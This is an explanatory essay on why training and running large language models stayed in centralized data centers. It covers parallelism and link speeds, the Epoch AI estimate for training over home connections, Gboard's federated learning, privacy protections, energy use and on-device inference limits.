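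*N* × (bytes per number) × 2(*d* − 1)/*d*,

where *d* is the number of copies. With many copies this comes to nearly twice the size of the gradients, and adding more copies hardly changes it. Each chip in Meta's run held 1/128 of the parameters, about 3.2 billion. At four bytes per gradient, about 25 gigabytes passed through each chip's link in every step. A link of 50 gigabytes per second needs half a second for that, and the chips can send the gradients of finished layers while they are still computing the others.

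Splitting a single copy of the model across many chips requires other methods. One is pipeline parallelism, which places successive layers on different machines, like stages of an assembly line. If the whole batch moves through four stages in one piece, each stage is idle three quarters of the time. Engineers therefore split the batch into micro-batches and feed them in one after another. With twelve micro-batches, each stage is idle a fifth of the time.

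Neighboring stages exchange only intermediate results, which are much smaller than the model. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates their size as the number of sequences × tokens per sequence × numbers per token × bytes per number. For one sequence of 8,192 tokens in Llama 3 405B, which uses 16,384 numbers for each token, the results total about 270 megabytes. A data center link carries them in about five milliseconds, while a home connection uploading at 60 megabits per second would take 36 seconds.

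Tensor parallelism divides the multiplications inside each layer, so eight chips might each hold an eighth of the layer's weights. It needs by far the most communication, because the chips have to combine their partial results, in an operation called an all-reduce, after every one or two multiplications. Li and colleagues measured models of 39 to 145 billion parameters and found that tensor parallelism produced more than 99% of the traffic. Each layer takes four all-reduces, and the chips usually can't continue until each one finishes. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, which makes 504 all-reduces for every micro-batch. These add 4.5 milliseconds of delay at a latency of 9 microseconds, but 25 seconds at 50 milliseconds, an ordinary latency between distant homes.

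Communication takes up a lot of training time even on purpose-built networks. Li and colleagues also examined five models that a company was training on 384 to 1,664 chips. The maximum share of time spent on communication ranged from 20% to 55%, depending on the model.

All the copies also have to finish a step before any can start the next, so one slow or broken chip holds up the whole run. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*. Most came from faults in the GPUs or their memory. This works out to one interruption per chip in nearly six years, so the individual chips were quite reliable. Meta could save the model's state regularly, replace a faulty machine with a spare and restart from the last save.

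If the run used 16,384 home computers instead, and each dropped out just once a day, one would drop out about every five seconds. A training step takes six seconds, so if every step needed every machine, most steps would be interrupted.

### Link speeds and the 5,000-year calculation

Engineers match each form of parallelism to a link fast enough for it. Tensor parallelism stays within a server, where special links join the chips. Pipeline parallelism can run across servers, and data parallelism uses the remaining links. The table gives typical link speeds for H100 systems and the internet, and the time a single link of each type would need to send Llama 3 405B's 810 gigabytes of weights.

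| Link | Data per second | Typical latency | Time for 810 gigabytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between chips in one server | 450 gigabytes | a few microseconds | 2 seconds |
| Between servers in one data center | 50 gigabytes | under 10 microseconds | 16 seconds |
| Good internet connection (300 megabits per second) | 0.04 gigabytes | tens to hundreds of milliseconds | 6 hours |
| Typical home upload (60 megabits per second) | 0.0075 gigabytes | tens to hundreds of milliseconds | 30 hours |

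The link inside a server is 60,000 times as fast as the home upload. Engineers have redesigned training runs because of much smaller differences. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on chips whose links within a server were slower than the H100's. As Avraham and colleagues describe, DeepSeek gave up tensor parallelism and limited how many servers the model could send each token to.

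DeepSeek-V3 is also the example in the best-known calculation of what home connections would do to ordinary training, from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The model has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. Suppose volunteers trained it with plain data parallelism, each holding a full copy, sending gradients as 32-bit numbers and uploading at 60 megabits per second. The factor of two in the first line comes from the all-reduce:

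- Each update takes 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days.
- The whole run takes 235,000 × 8 days ≈ 1.9 million days, or about 5,000 years.

More volunteers would not shorten this, because every participant must still send and receive the same amount of data for each update. The arithmetic would take only a trivial part of the total time. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters, about 37 billion, for each token. The rule of six therefore gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Folding@home at its reported 2020 peak would have done that much arithmetic in 16 days.

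Fiber connections that upload a gigabit per second would cut the time from 5,000 years to about 300, and 16-bit gradients would halve that to about 150. That is still far too long. According to Epoch AI, training runs rarely last more than six months, because the hardware and methods become outdated and developers don't want to release a model that is already behind.

The calculation assumes that each volunteer holds a full copy of DeepSeek-V3 and exchanges gradients after every step, and a careful engineer would change both. No home computer could hold a full copy, so volunteers would have to divide each copy among them. Each would then send gradients for only a small part of the model, but would also have to pass intermediate results over the same slow links. Copies can also train separately for many steps between exchanges, as in the DiLoCo family of methods. Epoch AI expects such methods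 to make much larger runs over the internet technically feasible, with some loss of quality. The 5,000-year figure is a fair measure of how unsuited the standard method was to dispersed machines when companies were deciding where to put their chips.

### How large a run can become before data movement limits it

Adding chips eventually stops helping inside a data center too. To train a larger model in the same time, engineers have to split its matrix multiplications into smaller pieces. Multiplying two *d*-by-*d* matrices takes about 2*d*^3 FLOP but only about 3*d*^2 memory reads and writes. As *d* shrinks, the arithmetic falls faster than the data movement, so the chips are idle for more of the time.

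Epoch AI estimates that, for a three-month run on 2024 hardware, the waiting becomes serious at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, 40 times the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4. If training computation grows fivefold each year, developers would reach that scale a little over two years after Grok 4's release in July 2025.

Latency sets a harder limit further out, and the derivation is short. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with *N* parameters needs 20*N*/*B* updates, where *B* is the number of tokens in a batch. A run of length *t* therefore leaves *tB*/(20*N*) seconds for each update. With tensor parallelism, Epoch AI assumes at least four exchanges per layer in each update, and each takes at least the latency of the link. The exchanges fit into the available time only if

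*N* ≤ *tB* / (80 × layers × latency).

A three-month training run with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds could train a model of at most about 400 trillion parameters, using about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. At an internet latency of 50 milliseconds, the limit falls to about 65 billion parameters and 5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. This lower limit applies only to runs that use tensor parallelism between distant machines, and unlimited bandwidth would not raise it.

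Larger batches would raise both limits, since the chips would exchange results less often for the same amount of text. But beyond a certain size, which is uncertain for the largest models, a larger batch improves each update very little. If that size rises as fast as one 2024 study found, efficient training could continue to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, 150 times Epoch AI's main estimate.

Faster chips alone don't solve the problem. Epoch AI found that the H100 had a lower maximum efficient scale than its predecessor, the A100, because its arithmetic had improved more than its memory and links. Manufacturers have since concentrated on the links. In Nvidia's NVL72 racks, 72 chips share the kind of fast connection that previously joined eight, and each chip's connection is twice as fast as the H100's. This gives engineers more room for tensor parallelism and should raise the efficient limit somewhat.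 But each chip also does arithmetic more than twice as fast as an H100, so the balance within a chip is not clearly better. Latency has improved less than any other relevant measure. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel through a kilometer of fiber, so chips that must exchange data within a few microseconds have to be close together.

### The economics of one large site

The chips training a model had to be close together because links between distant chips were slow. The cost structure of training explains why so few organizations trained frontier models and why each built on such a large scale.

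Training is a fixed cost. Meta's run comes to about 26 million chip-hours, or 66 million dollars at an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, before salaries, data and failed experiments. That is 66 cents per person if a hundred million people use the model and $6,600 per person if ten thousand do. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. A company with many users can therefore afford a much larger run than one with few, and the better model attracts more users. Each answer also costs money to compute, but a busy data center can reduce that cost by processing many users' requests together.

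The chips at a large site also share one grid connection, one cooling system and one high-speed network, which spreads the cost of each. A few technicians on each shift can deal with a failure every three hours, whereas 16,384 households would each need someone to notice that the computer had stopped. When Epoch AI has no better evidence about a site, it assumes that cooling and other overhead at peak add 20% to the power needed for computing at operators such as Google and Amazon, and 40% at other operators (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). At a site with 1,000 megawatts of computing equipment, the difference is 200 megawatts.

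The largest site by power in November 2026 was the Project Rainier campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, whose equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis could draw 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, could draw 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The figures for the three sites are estimates by Epoch AI, which expects about four fifths of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the three could easily be different.

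Ranking the data centers by computing capacity changes the order, because newer chips do more work per watt. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, which uses Epoch AI's estimates, puts Colossus 2 first with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. New Carlisle follows with 818,000 and Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta with 769,000. The record was about 100,000 in September 2024 and has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

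Llama 3 405B would be a small training run for a site of this size. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that Fairwater Atlanta could train at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s after allowing for ordinary inefficiency. At that speed, it could do the computation for Meta's 67-day run in a day and a half, and the computation for Grok 4 in 19 days. Operators divide their sites among many jobs, so a site's full capacity is an upper limit on the computing power available to any one run.

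Few organizations can afford to build a data center for frontier training. The largest cost tens of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI, and Kiplinger puts two planned Stargate sites, in New Mexico and Texas, at about $60 billion each. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital investments in 2025, up from $224 billion the year before, and Quartz (2026) reports a projection of $600 to $700 billion for 2026. A volunteer network would avoid most of the expense of building a data center because its members already own their machines, but it would have no way to buy fast links between them.

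Concentrating training in one data center gets harder as the site grows, because local grids can supply only so much power and neighbors object. The planned Stratos data center in Utah would use more electricity than the whole state does if built out to 9 gigawatts, and Kiplinger reports that opposition and lawsuits have delayed the project's start. These obstacles are one reason the largest companies have looked for ways to train a model across several sites.

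### Why the data could come to the chips

The training data was compact enough to bring to the chips. A token of English text takes about four bytes, so 15 trillion tokens fit into about 60 terabytes, which is a few large hard drives. A link of 100 gigabits per second copies that much in 80 minutes. If the data had been scattered among billions of devices and too large to move, training might have had to happen where the data was stored.

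Text makes up a tiny part of the traffic during a training run. A batch of 16 million tokens is about 64 megabytes for the entire cluster, while each of the 16,384 chips sends about 25 gigabytes of gradients in the same step. Over a million steps, one chip sends about 400 times as much data as the entire text collection contains. It was therefore much more efficient to move the text once to closely connected chips than to leave it where it was and send gradients back and forth.

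The text was also easy to get. Avesani and colleagues list the usual sources as web crawls, books, academic archives, code repositories and Wikipedia, most of which were already on servers that developers could copy from. Networks contributed to the rise of AI because people spent decades putting their knowledge online, and companies then collected it in one place. Patel and Han measured large gains from better data, which came from wider collection and better filtering. A central team can do both with access to the full collection.

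Embedded devices produce far more data than this, but little of it was useful for training language models. A security camera recording at 4 megabits per second fills 43 gigabytes a day, so 1,400 cameras match the 60 terabytes in a day. Nearly all of their footage shows an empty hallway or parking lot. A washing machine's vibration readings help predict when its bearings will wear out, but contain nothing about law or chemistry. A page of text, by contrast, is something a person has already selected and condensed from experience. Sensor data may matter more for robots and self-driving cars, where developers need recordings of the physical world, but a company can still upload the useful fraction and discard the rest.

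Later stages of training have used data generated in the data center itself. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use it to teach models skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. It is less tightly coupled than pretraining, because the machines making the attempts can use a version of the model several updates old. Generating attempts can also take more chip time than computing the updates. Reinforcement learning is therefore better suited than pretraining to dispersed machines, although the largest developers already had the chips for it.

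People everywhere give feedback on commercial assistants when they rate an answer or ask for a new one, and the developer can collect it easily because the conversations already pass through its servers. What people type in other apps is harder to obtain. Private messages typed on a phone's keyboard would be useful for training a model to predict the next word, but users have good reasons not to share them.

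## Training on phones with federated learning

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, suggests the next word as people type. People write differently to their friends than they do on web pages, so Google began using federated learning to train some of Gboard's models on the messages stored on people's phones. Gboard had over a billion installs in 2018, according to *Applied Federated Learning* (2018). It is probably the closest any real system has come to learning across a vast number of small networked processors.

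### Federated averaging

The method comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less but to have plenty of idle processor time, so they had each phone do more arithmetic between exchanges. One round of their algorithm, federated averaging, goes like this:

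1. A central server picks some of the available phones and sends them the model's current parameters.
2. Each phone trains the model on its own data, usually for several steps of gradient descent.
3. Each phone sends back its new parameters and the number of examples it used.
4. The server averages the parameters, giving each phone a weight proportional to its number of examples. The next round starts from this average.

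With *K* phones, the fourth step is

*w* = (*n*₁/*n*) × *w*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*) × *w*₂ + … + (*n*_K/*n*) × *w*_K,

where *w*₁ is the parameter value that the first phone sends back, *n*₁ is its number of examples, and *n* is the total for all the phones in the round.

Suppose a model has one parameter, its estimate of how often "morning" follows "good". The estimate starts at 0.5, and each training step moves it halfway toward the true share in the phone's own messages. Three phones take two steps each:

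| Phone | Uses of "good" | Followed by "morning" | Share | After step 1 | After step 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| B | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| C | 60 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The server computes 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.575 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.3725. Across all the messages, "morning" followed "good" 33 times out of 100, so one round moved the estimate three quarters of the way from 0.5 to the correct 0.33. An unweighted average would have moved it the wrong way, to 0.525, because phone A's ten examples would have counted as much as phone C's sixty.

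Local steps can greatly reduce the number of exchanges. McMahan and colleagues simulated phones by grouping 10 million social media posts by author, then trained a next-word model of about 5 million parameters on them. With local steps, the model reached their target accuracy in 35 rounds, compared with 820 when each simulated phone computed only one gradient per round.

Uneven data can reduce this advantage. In a test on handwritten digits where every simulated phone had a random mix of digits, the best setting needed 18 rounds, compared with 626 for exchanging gradients at every step. When most phones had only two of the ten digits, it needed 173 rounds compared with 483, and some settings were slower than exchanging gradients. Too much local training could also make a model stop improving, because the copies drifted too far apart.

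Averaging also depends on a common starting point. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two models that had started from different random parameters, the result was much worse than either model, but when the two had started from the same parameters, the average was better than both. Household devices that had trained separately could not pool their knowledge just by averaging their parameters, even if they all used the same kind of model. *AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the local steps of the DiLoCo methods back to federated averaging.

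### Privacy and access to better data

Updates can reveal information about a person's messages even when the messages stay on the phone. In the example, a server that knows the starting value and the two training steps can work backward from phone A's 0.80 and learn that its owner followed "good" with "morning" nine times out of ten. A real update contains millions of numbers and may reveal much more.

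Google added two protections. The first, secure aggregation, lets the server compute the sum of the updates without access to any single one. In a simplified version, each phone multiplies its result by its number of examples, which gives 8 for A, 17.25 for B and 12 for C. A and B share a secret number, say 50, which A adds and B subtracts. B and C share another, say 30, which B adds and C subtracts. The server receives 58, −2.75 and −18. Each number reveals little on its own, but the secret numbers cancel in the sum, which is still 37.25. Dividing by the 100 examples gives 0.3725 again.

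The second protection, differential privacy, limits what the finished model can reveal about any one device. The system caps the size of each phone's update and adds random noise to the total, so the model would be nearly the same whether or not a particular phone took part. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google had trained and released more than twenty Gboard language models with differential privacy guarantees and would require these guarantees for all future Gboard language models.

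These guarantees are the main reason Google began using so many phones per round. Xu and colleagues compared runs that used 500 phones per round with runs that used 6,500 phones and thirteen times as much noise. Final accuracy was similar or slightly better with more phones. The extra phones therefore mainly strengthened privacy and did little to make the model more capable.

Training on private data improved the word suggestions in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes an early model whose first suggestion was right 16.4% of the time, up from 13.0% for the older word-counting method. The model matched a neural network that Google had trained on servers with other text, and did better than that network in live tests with users.

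Federated learning can also help organizations that cannot or will not share their records. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a 2019 survey, calls this cross-silo learning, to distinguish it from cross-device learning on phones. Researchers have since built cross-silo systems for hospitals' medical records and banks' fraud data. These systems avoid many of the difficulties of training on phones because they involve only a few institutions, which have their own servers.

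### What kept the models small

Google's engineers choose the model, write the training plan and test it on simulated phones. A central server then starts each round, selects the phones that take part and merges their results. The phones supply data and computation, but they don't average their models with one another.

A phone can take part only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection such as home Wi-Fi, and it stops if its owner picks it up. Bonawitz and colleagues found that 6 to 10% of the chosen phones dropped out of a round, so the server typically invited 30% more phones than it needed and ignored the slowest ones. Participation also varied fourfold over the day, because most people charge their phones at night.

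The early Gboard model had 1.4 million parameters. Training it took 3,000 rounds over five days, using 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. That was roughly seven times slower than comparable training in a data center. Bonawitz and colleagues consider this comparison secondary because the aim was to use data that the data center did not have.

Using more phones did not solve the speed problem. Adding phones helped less beyond a few hundred per round, for much the same reason that very large batches stop helping inside a data center. In one of the digit tests by McMahan and colleagues, increasing the simulated phones per round from 10 to 100 reduced the number of rounds only from 664 to 380.

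The models grew slowly:

| Gboard models | Parameters | Where the training arithmetic happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early next-word model, described in 2019 | 1.4 million | A few hundred phones per round |
| Models with differential privacy, 2023 | 2.4 to 6.4 million | At least 6,500 phones per round |
| Models trained on secure servers, 2026 | Up to 10 million | As few as 14 server machines |

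Google trained even the 2023 models partly in a data center. It first trained them there on public web text, which reduced the training needed on phones by about 1,000 rounds.

*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit for training on phones at about 10 to 20 million parameters. It names the phones' memory and computing power as the main bottleneck for larger models. Ordinary training of a model with a billion parameters would need some 16 gigabytes of memory, more than most phones have in total. The network matters too. At four bytes per parameter, a model of 20 million parameters takes 80 seconds to upload at 1 megabyte per second. A model of a billion parameters would take more than an hour, so the uploads alone would take about 140 days over 3,000 rounds. Compression reduces these figures, but not by enough to train a frontier model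 such as Llama 3 405B, which has about 20,000 times as many parameters as the largest model within the limit.

Training on phones limited the size of these models, but Google also had reason to keep them small wherever it trained them, because a keyboard has to offer suggestions between one tap and the next.

### The energy used by phones and data centers

Researchers at Google have also compared the energy use of the two kinds of training, with data mostly from around 2021. Their test model had only about 10,000 parameters and inferred which business or landmark a phone was at. They estimated the energy needed to process 10 million training examples. The average phone held 16 examples and went through them ten times, processing 160 per session, so the training took 62,500 sessions.

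| Use of energy | Joules per session | Kilojoules for 62,500 sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone: staying awake, Wi-Fi and arithmetic | 2.97 | 186 |
| Home broadband and Google's servers | 6.1 | 381 |
| Total | 9.07 | 567 |

The same work in a data center took about 47 kilojoules on one of Google's TPU chips and its host server, a twelfth as much as federated training. The researchers also report an average of 59 kilojoules over three runs, which would make it about a tenth. Two thirds of the energy for federated training went to the network and the servers that coordinated the phones, and less than a quarter went to computation on the phones.

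The researchers call the comparison a ballpark estimate and list reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. They had not adapted the job to the TPU, which was idle more than 99% of the time, so a better setup would have used much less energy. They also left out the energy for preparing the raw data in the data center. The server figure in the federated estimate was an average over all of Google's federated models and probably too high for such a small one. But including a share of home broadband's fixed energy use would have raised the federated total about fourfold, to 2.3 megajoules. With more examples on each phone, the overhead per example would have been lower. The researchers also did not check whether 10 million examples were enough to finish training the model.

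Chargers add to the phones' disadvantage. The researchers estimated that a phone and its chargers together draw 3.1 times as much energy as the phone itself uses, because people own several chargers and leave them plugged in, and wireless ones waste a lot. Google's data centers draw only about 1.1 times as much energy as their computers use. However, multiplying a phone's training energy by 3.1 overstates the energy that training adds, because an empty charger wastes the same amount whether or not the phone trains a model.

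The researchers also estimated that training took about 40% of the energy that Google's data centers used for machine learning, but only about 0.3% of what phones used for it. Nearly all the rest on phones went to inference. The largest of three typical federated jobs trained a Gboard model in 150,000 phone sessions a day, at 75.5 joules each. Together, these sessions used 3.1 kilowatt-hours a day, which would run a single H100 for less than five hours. Google had access to an enormous number of phones but used very little of their capacity for training.

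### Federated training in 2025 and 2026

Companies still use federated learning for narrow tasks that depend on personal behavior. Google's uses include emoji suggestions, replies in its messaging app, text selection and recognizing spoken commands, according to Daly, Eichner and colleagues. Apple has worked on a model that decides which app should handle a spoken request, such as playing music. In *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) simulated its training before moving to real devices. With 10,000 devices per round, the federated model chose correctly 85.2% of the time, compared with 85.6% for ordinary central training. With 1,000 devices, it reached 83%. When they updated an existing model, retraining only its top layer worked better than retraining all of it and reduced the data to send.

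Phones have become powerful enough to adjust much larger models for a single user. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on an iPhone 17 Pro. They kept the original parameters fixed, stored them at four bits each, and trained only a small set of added parameters called an adapter. Training on 405 of one user's product reviews took 1.74 hours and used 47% of a battery charge. On a test of tagging movies the way a particular user would, adapters trained on the phone did as well as those trained on a server.

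The experiment ran into tight limits even on one of the best phones available. The operating system shut down any training that used more than about 6 of the phone's 12 gigabytes of memory. Heat halved the training speed, mostly within minutes, and pausing to let the phone cool made the whole job slower. The app had to stay open with the screen on. A full charge was enough for about 1.3 million training tokens, less than a user with 987 reviews would have needed. Meta's cluster processed 16 million tokens every six seconds while training a model 135 times as large. Each adapter served only one person, and the underlying model's knowledge of language came from training elsewhere.

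Google has meanwhile moved the training of some Gboard models off the phones. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) at Google had suggested in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* that secure server hardware could play a larger role with newer generative models. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe the new system in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. Phones encrypt their training examples and upload them. The servers can decrypt the examples only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that shields data from the machine's own operator. This environment runs only programs that Google has listed in a public log, where outsiders can inspect them. Researchers have found weaknesses in the current hardware, so the protection is not perfect.

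The old system's problems explain much of the change. When Google used it to train a Japanese model for 38 days, 35.5 million devices were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months and had a stronger privacy guarantee, and users typed just as fast with it as with the old model.

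Google still calls this federated learning because in 2024 its researchers proposed defining the term by users' control over their data rather than by where the computing happens. In the new system, phones supply examples and run the finished keyboard model, but servers train it.

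## Running a model on shared servers or on a personal device

Companies run most large language models on shared servers because a server chip that handles many requests together uses its memory and electricity far more efficiently than a phone can, and the largest models don't fit on a phone. Still, inference looks much easier to spread across devices than training. One person's question doesn't depend on anyone else's, so a billion phones could each run a copy of the same model without exchanging any data, much as Folding@home's volunteers each simulated a separate stretch of a protein's movement. Gboard's small models already run this way.

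### One reading of the weights for many users

A language model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, and in decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time. Prefill uses each weight for many tokens, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each decoding step uses each weight for only one token, and the chip's arithmetic units are idle while they wait for the memory.

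The least time that one new token can take follows from a formula in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026):

time per token = (bytes of weights + bytes of cache) ÷ memory bandwidth.

The key-value cache holds numbers that the model computed for earlier tokens in a conversation and needs again for each new token.

A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 4 gigabytes. In a common design, the cache grows by about 131 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 2,000 tokens adds 0.26 gigabytes. The iPhone 16 Pro reads its memory at 60 gigabytes per second (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, *Intelligence per Watt*, 2025), while an H100 reads its memory at 3,350 gigabytes per second (SemiAnalysis, *NVIDIA H100 SXM*).

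| Chip | Users at once | Gigabytes read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iPhone 16 Pro | 1 | 4.3 | 71 milliseconds | 14 | 14 |
| H100 | 1 | 4.3 | 1.3 milliseconds | 790 | 790 |
| H100 | 64 | 20.8 | 6.2 milliseconds | 160 | 10,300 |

These are upper limits, and real systems are slower. A newer phone with a memory bandwidth of about 77 gigabytes per second would reach 18 tokens per second.

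With one user, the H100 is 56 times as fast as the phone because its memory is 56 times as fast. But its arithmetic units are idle for almost 99% of each step, since the arithmetic for one token takes only about 0.016 milliseconds at the rated speed. Batching uses this idle capacity by processing many users' requests together, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. With 64 users, each still gets text faster than anyone can read it, and total output rises thirteenfold, so one chip produces as much text as about 730 phones.

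The output doesn't rise 64-fold because every conversation has its own cache. *Cache-Resident LLM Inference in GB-Scale Last-Level Caches* (2026) likewise notes that a batch can share the weights but gains nothing in attention, the step in which the model uses earlier parts of a conversation. In the example, the 64 caches add up to 16.8 gigabytes, four times the size of the weights. Even with an unlimited batch, output could not exceed 3,350 ÷ 0.262 ≈ 12,800 tokens per second, and longer conversations lower that limit. *SLIM* (2026) examines this plateau and cites several earlier studies that also found cache traffic to be the main bottleneck at large batch sizes.

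The gain in energy efficiency is similar in size. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran Alibaba's Qwen3 8B model on Nvidia's B200, a newer chip than the H100. A query took 6,449 joules when the chip handled one at a time and 548 joules in a batch of 64. Across three models, batching raised the number of correct answers per joule 11- to 20-fold. With the 8B model, the B200 running batches gave about 28 times as many correct answers per joule as Apple's M4 Max, a desktop and laptop chip, running one query at a time. The comparison covers only the processors, not cooling or the rest of the server.

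A phone has one user and little spare memory, so its software can seldom batch anything. In *Mobile AI is different* (2026), an engineer who prepares models for phones describes rewriting models to run steps one after another, even when they could run in parallel, so that they need less memory at any moment.

### Idle phones and models that do not fit

Most phones also do little computing for most of the day. Suppose someone gets 20 answers of 500 tokens each. At 14 tokens per second, the phone needs 12 minutes, or less than 1% of the day. An H100 that produces 10,300 tokens per second and is busy half the time could serve about 45,000 such people. Together, their phones have about 800 times the H100's memory bandwidth. Long prompts, larger models and evening peaks in demand would considerably reduce the number of people it could serve. But a provider with customers in many time zones can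 keep a chip much busier than one owner can keep a phone.

Idle hardware matters less when its owner has already paid for it. People buy phones for other reasons, so running a model on one uses only electricity and battery life. Idle hardware matters more when the model needs something they would not otherwise have bought, usually more memory.

On a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory, an app can reliably use only about 2, according to *Mobile AI is different*. If it uses more, the operating system may shut it down. An outside developer would therefore struggle to run even the 4-gigabyte model in the example, and would need one with fewer than about 4 billion parameters. A phone maker can reserve more memory for its own built-in model, but that leaves less for other apps.

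The largest open-weight models are far beyond this range. DeepSeek R1 has 670 gigabytes of weights and needs about another gigabyte for each 32,000-token conversation, according to *BOOST* (2026). A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights and more than 400 such conversations. Someone who bought the same server for personal use would still need 670 gigabytes for the weights, but would rarely have more than one request to process at a time.

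Splitting R1 among phones would make it very slow. It has 61 layers of about 11 gigabytes each, so one layer would need several phones. Generating each token would require at least 60 transfers between phones, which would take at least three seconds at 50 milliseconds per transfer.

More powerful home computers do better. In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026), Chen, Duan and colleagues divided a 30-billion-parameter model among three gaming GPUs. Network transfers took 17.8% of the inference time when the GPUs were in one data center and 56.6% when they were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Their system, BloomBee, compresses the intermediate results and keeps computing while it sends them, which raised output by up to 76% over earlier systems of this kind. They recommend it for work that can wait,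 such as processing a large set of documents overnight.

### How small models became good

Small models can do much more than they could a few years ago, in good part because of distillation, quantization and mixture-of-experts designs.

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. The training sentence "I really like chocolate" shows the student only one word that can follow "I really like". A teacher might give "chocolate" a probability of 50%, "coffee" 20% and "music" 10%, and a student trained to match all these probabilities learns more from the same sentence. Developers can also have the teacher write complete answers and train the student on those. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B on answers written by R1. The distilled model scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 47% for Alibaba's own version,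 according to Epoch AI. Part of the gain required longer answers, because the student had learned from R1 to reason at length before answering.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Suppose four weights are 0.31, −0.12, 0.68 and −0.70. The software can divide them by a common scale of 0.1 and round the results to 3, −1, 7 and −7, each of which fits in 4 bits. Multiplying by the scale then recovers the weights as 0.3, −0.1, 0.7 and −0.7. A model at 4 bits takes about a quarter of the memory it needs at 16 bits, and the chip reads it about four times as fast.

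The rounding makes answers somewhat worse. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points from 16 bits to 8, and by about the same amount from 8 to 4. Qwen3 14B scored 54.5% on a test of graduate-level knowledge at 16 bits and 49.0% at 4 bits. At 4 bits it takes about 7 gigabytes of memory, while the smaller Qwen3 4B takes slightly more at 16 bits and scored 48.5%. When memory is the limit, a larger model at lower precision is often the better choice. Quantization makes local models practical, but data centers benefit from it too, so servers keep their advantage.

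A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, a computer must store 17.5 gigabytes but reads only about 1.5 gigabytes per token. The M4 Max has a memory bandwidth of 546 gigabytes per second, so it could produce up to 360 tokens per second, compared with about 30 if the model used all 35 billion parameters for every token. The design suits computers with a lot of fairly slow memory, such as Apple's larger Macs. It helps phones much less, because they still have to store every expert.

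All three techniques affect how much of the result of a large training run fits on a small machine, but the training itself happened mostly in data centers. Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger open-weight model of 2025, took about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. An iPhone 16 Pro running at its full rated speed would need about 4,400 years to do that much computation. Distillation adds to the dependence on data centers because the developer has to train the teacher model before training the student to imitate it.

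### What local models could answer in 2025

*Intelligence per Watt* is the largest study of how much work personal computers could take over from servers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, at Stanford University and the company Together AI, collected about a million queries. Half were prompts people had sent to ChatGPT, and nearly all the rest were reasoning questions from fields such as mathematics and physics. The researchers ran more than 20 models on eight kinds of hardware and recorded accuracy, power and time. They counted a model as local if it used at most 20 billion parameters per token.

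| Year | Best local model | Hardware and its memory | Queries answered correctly | Accuracy per watt (thousandths) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Quadro RTX 6000 workstation card, 24 gigabytes | 23.2% | 0.79 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | RTX 6000 Ada workstation card, 48 gigabytes | 48.7% | 1.80 |
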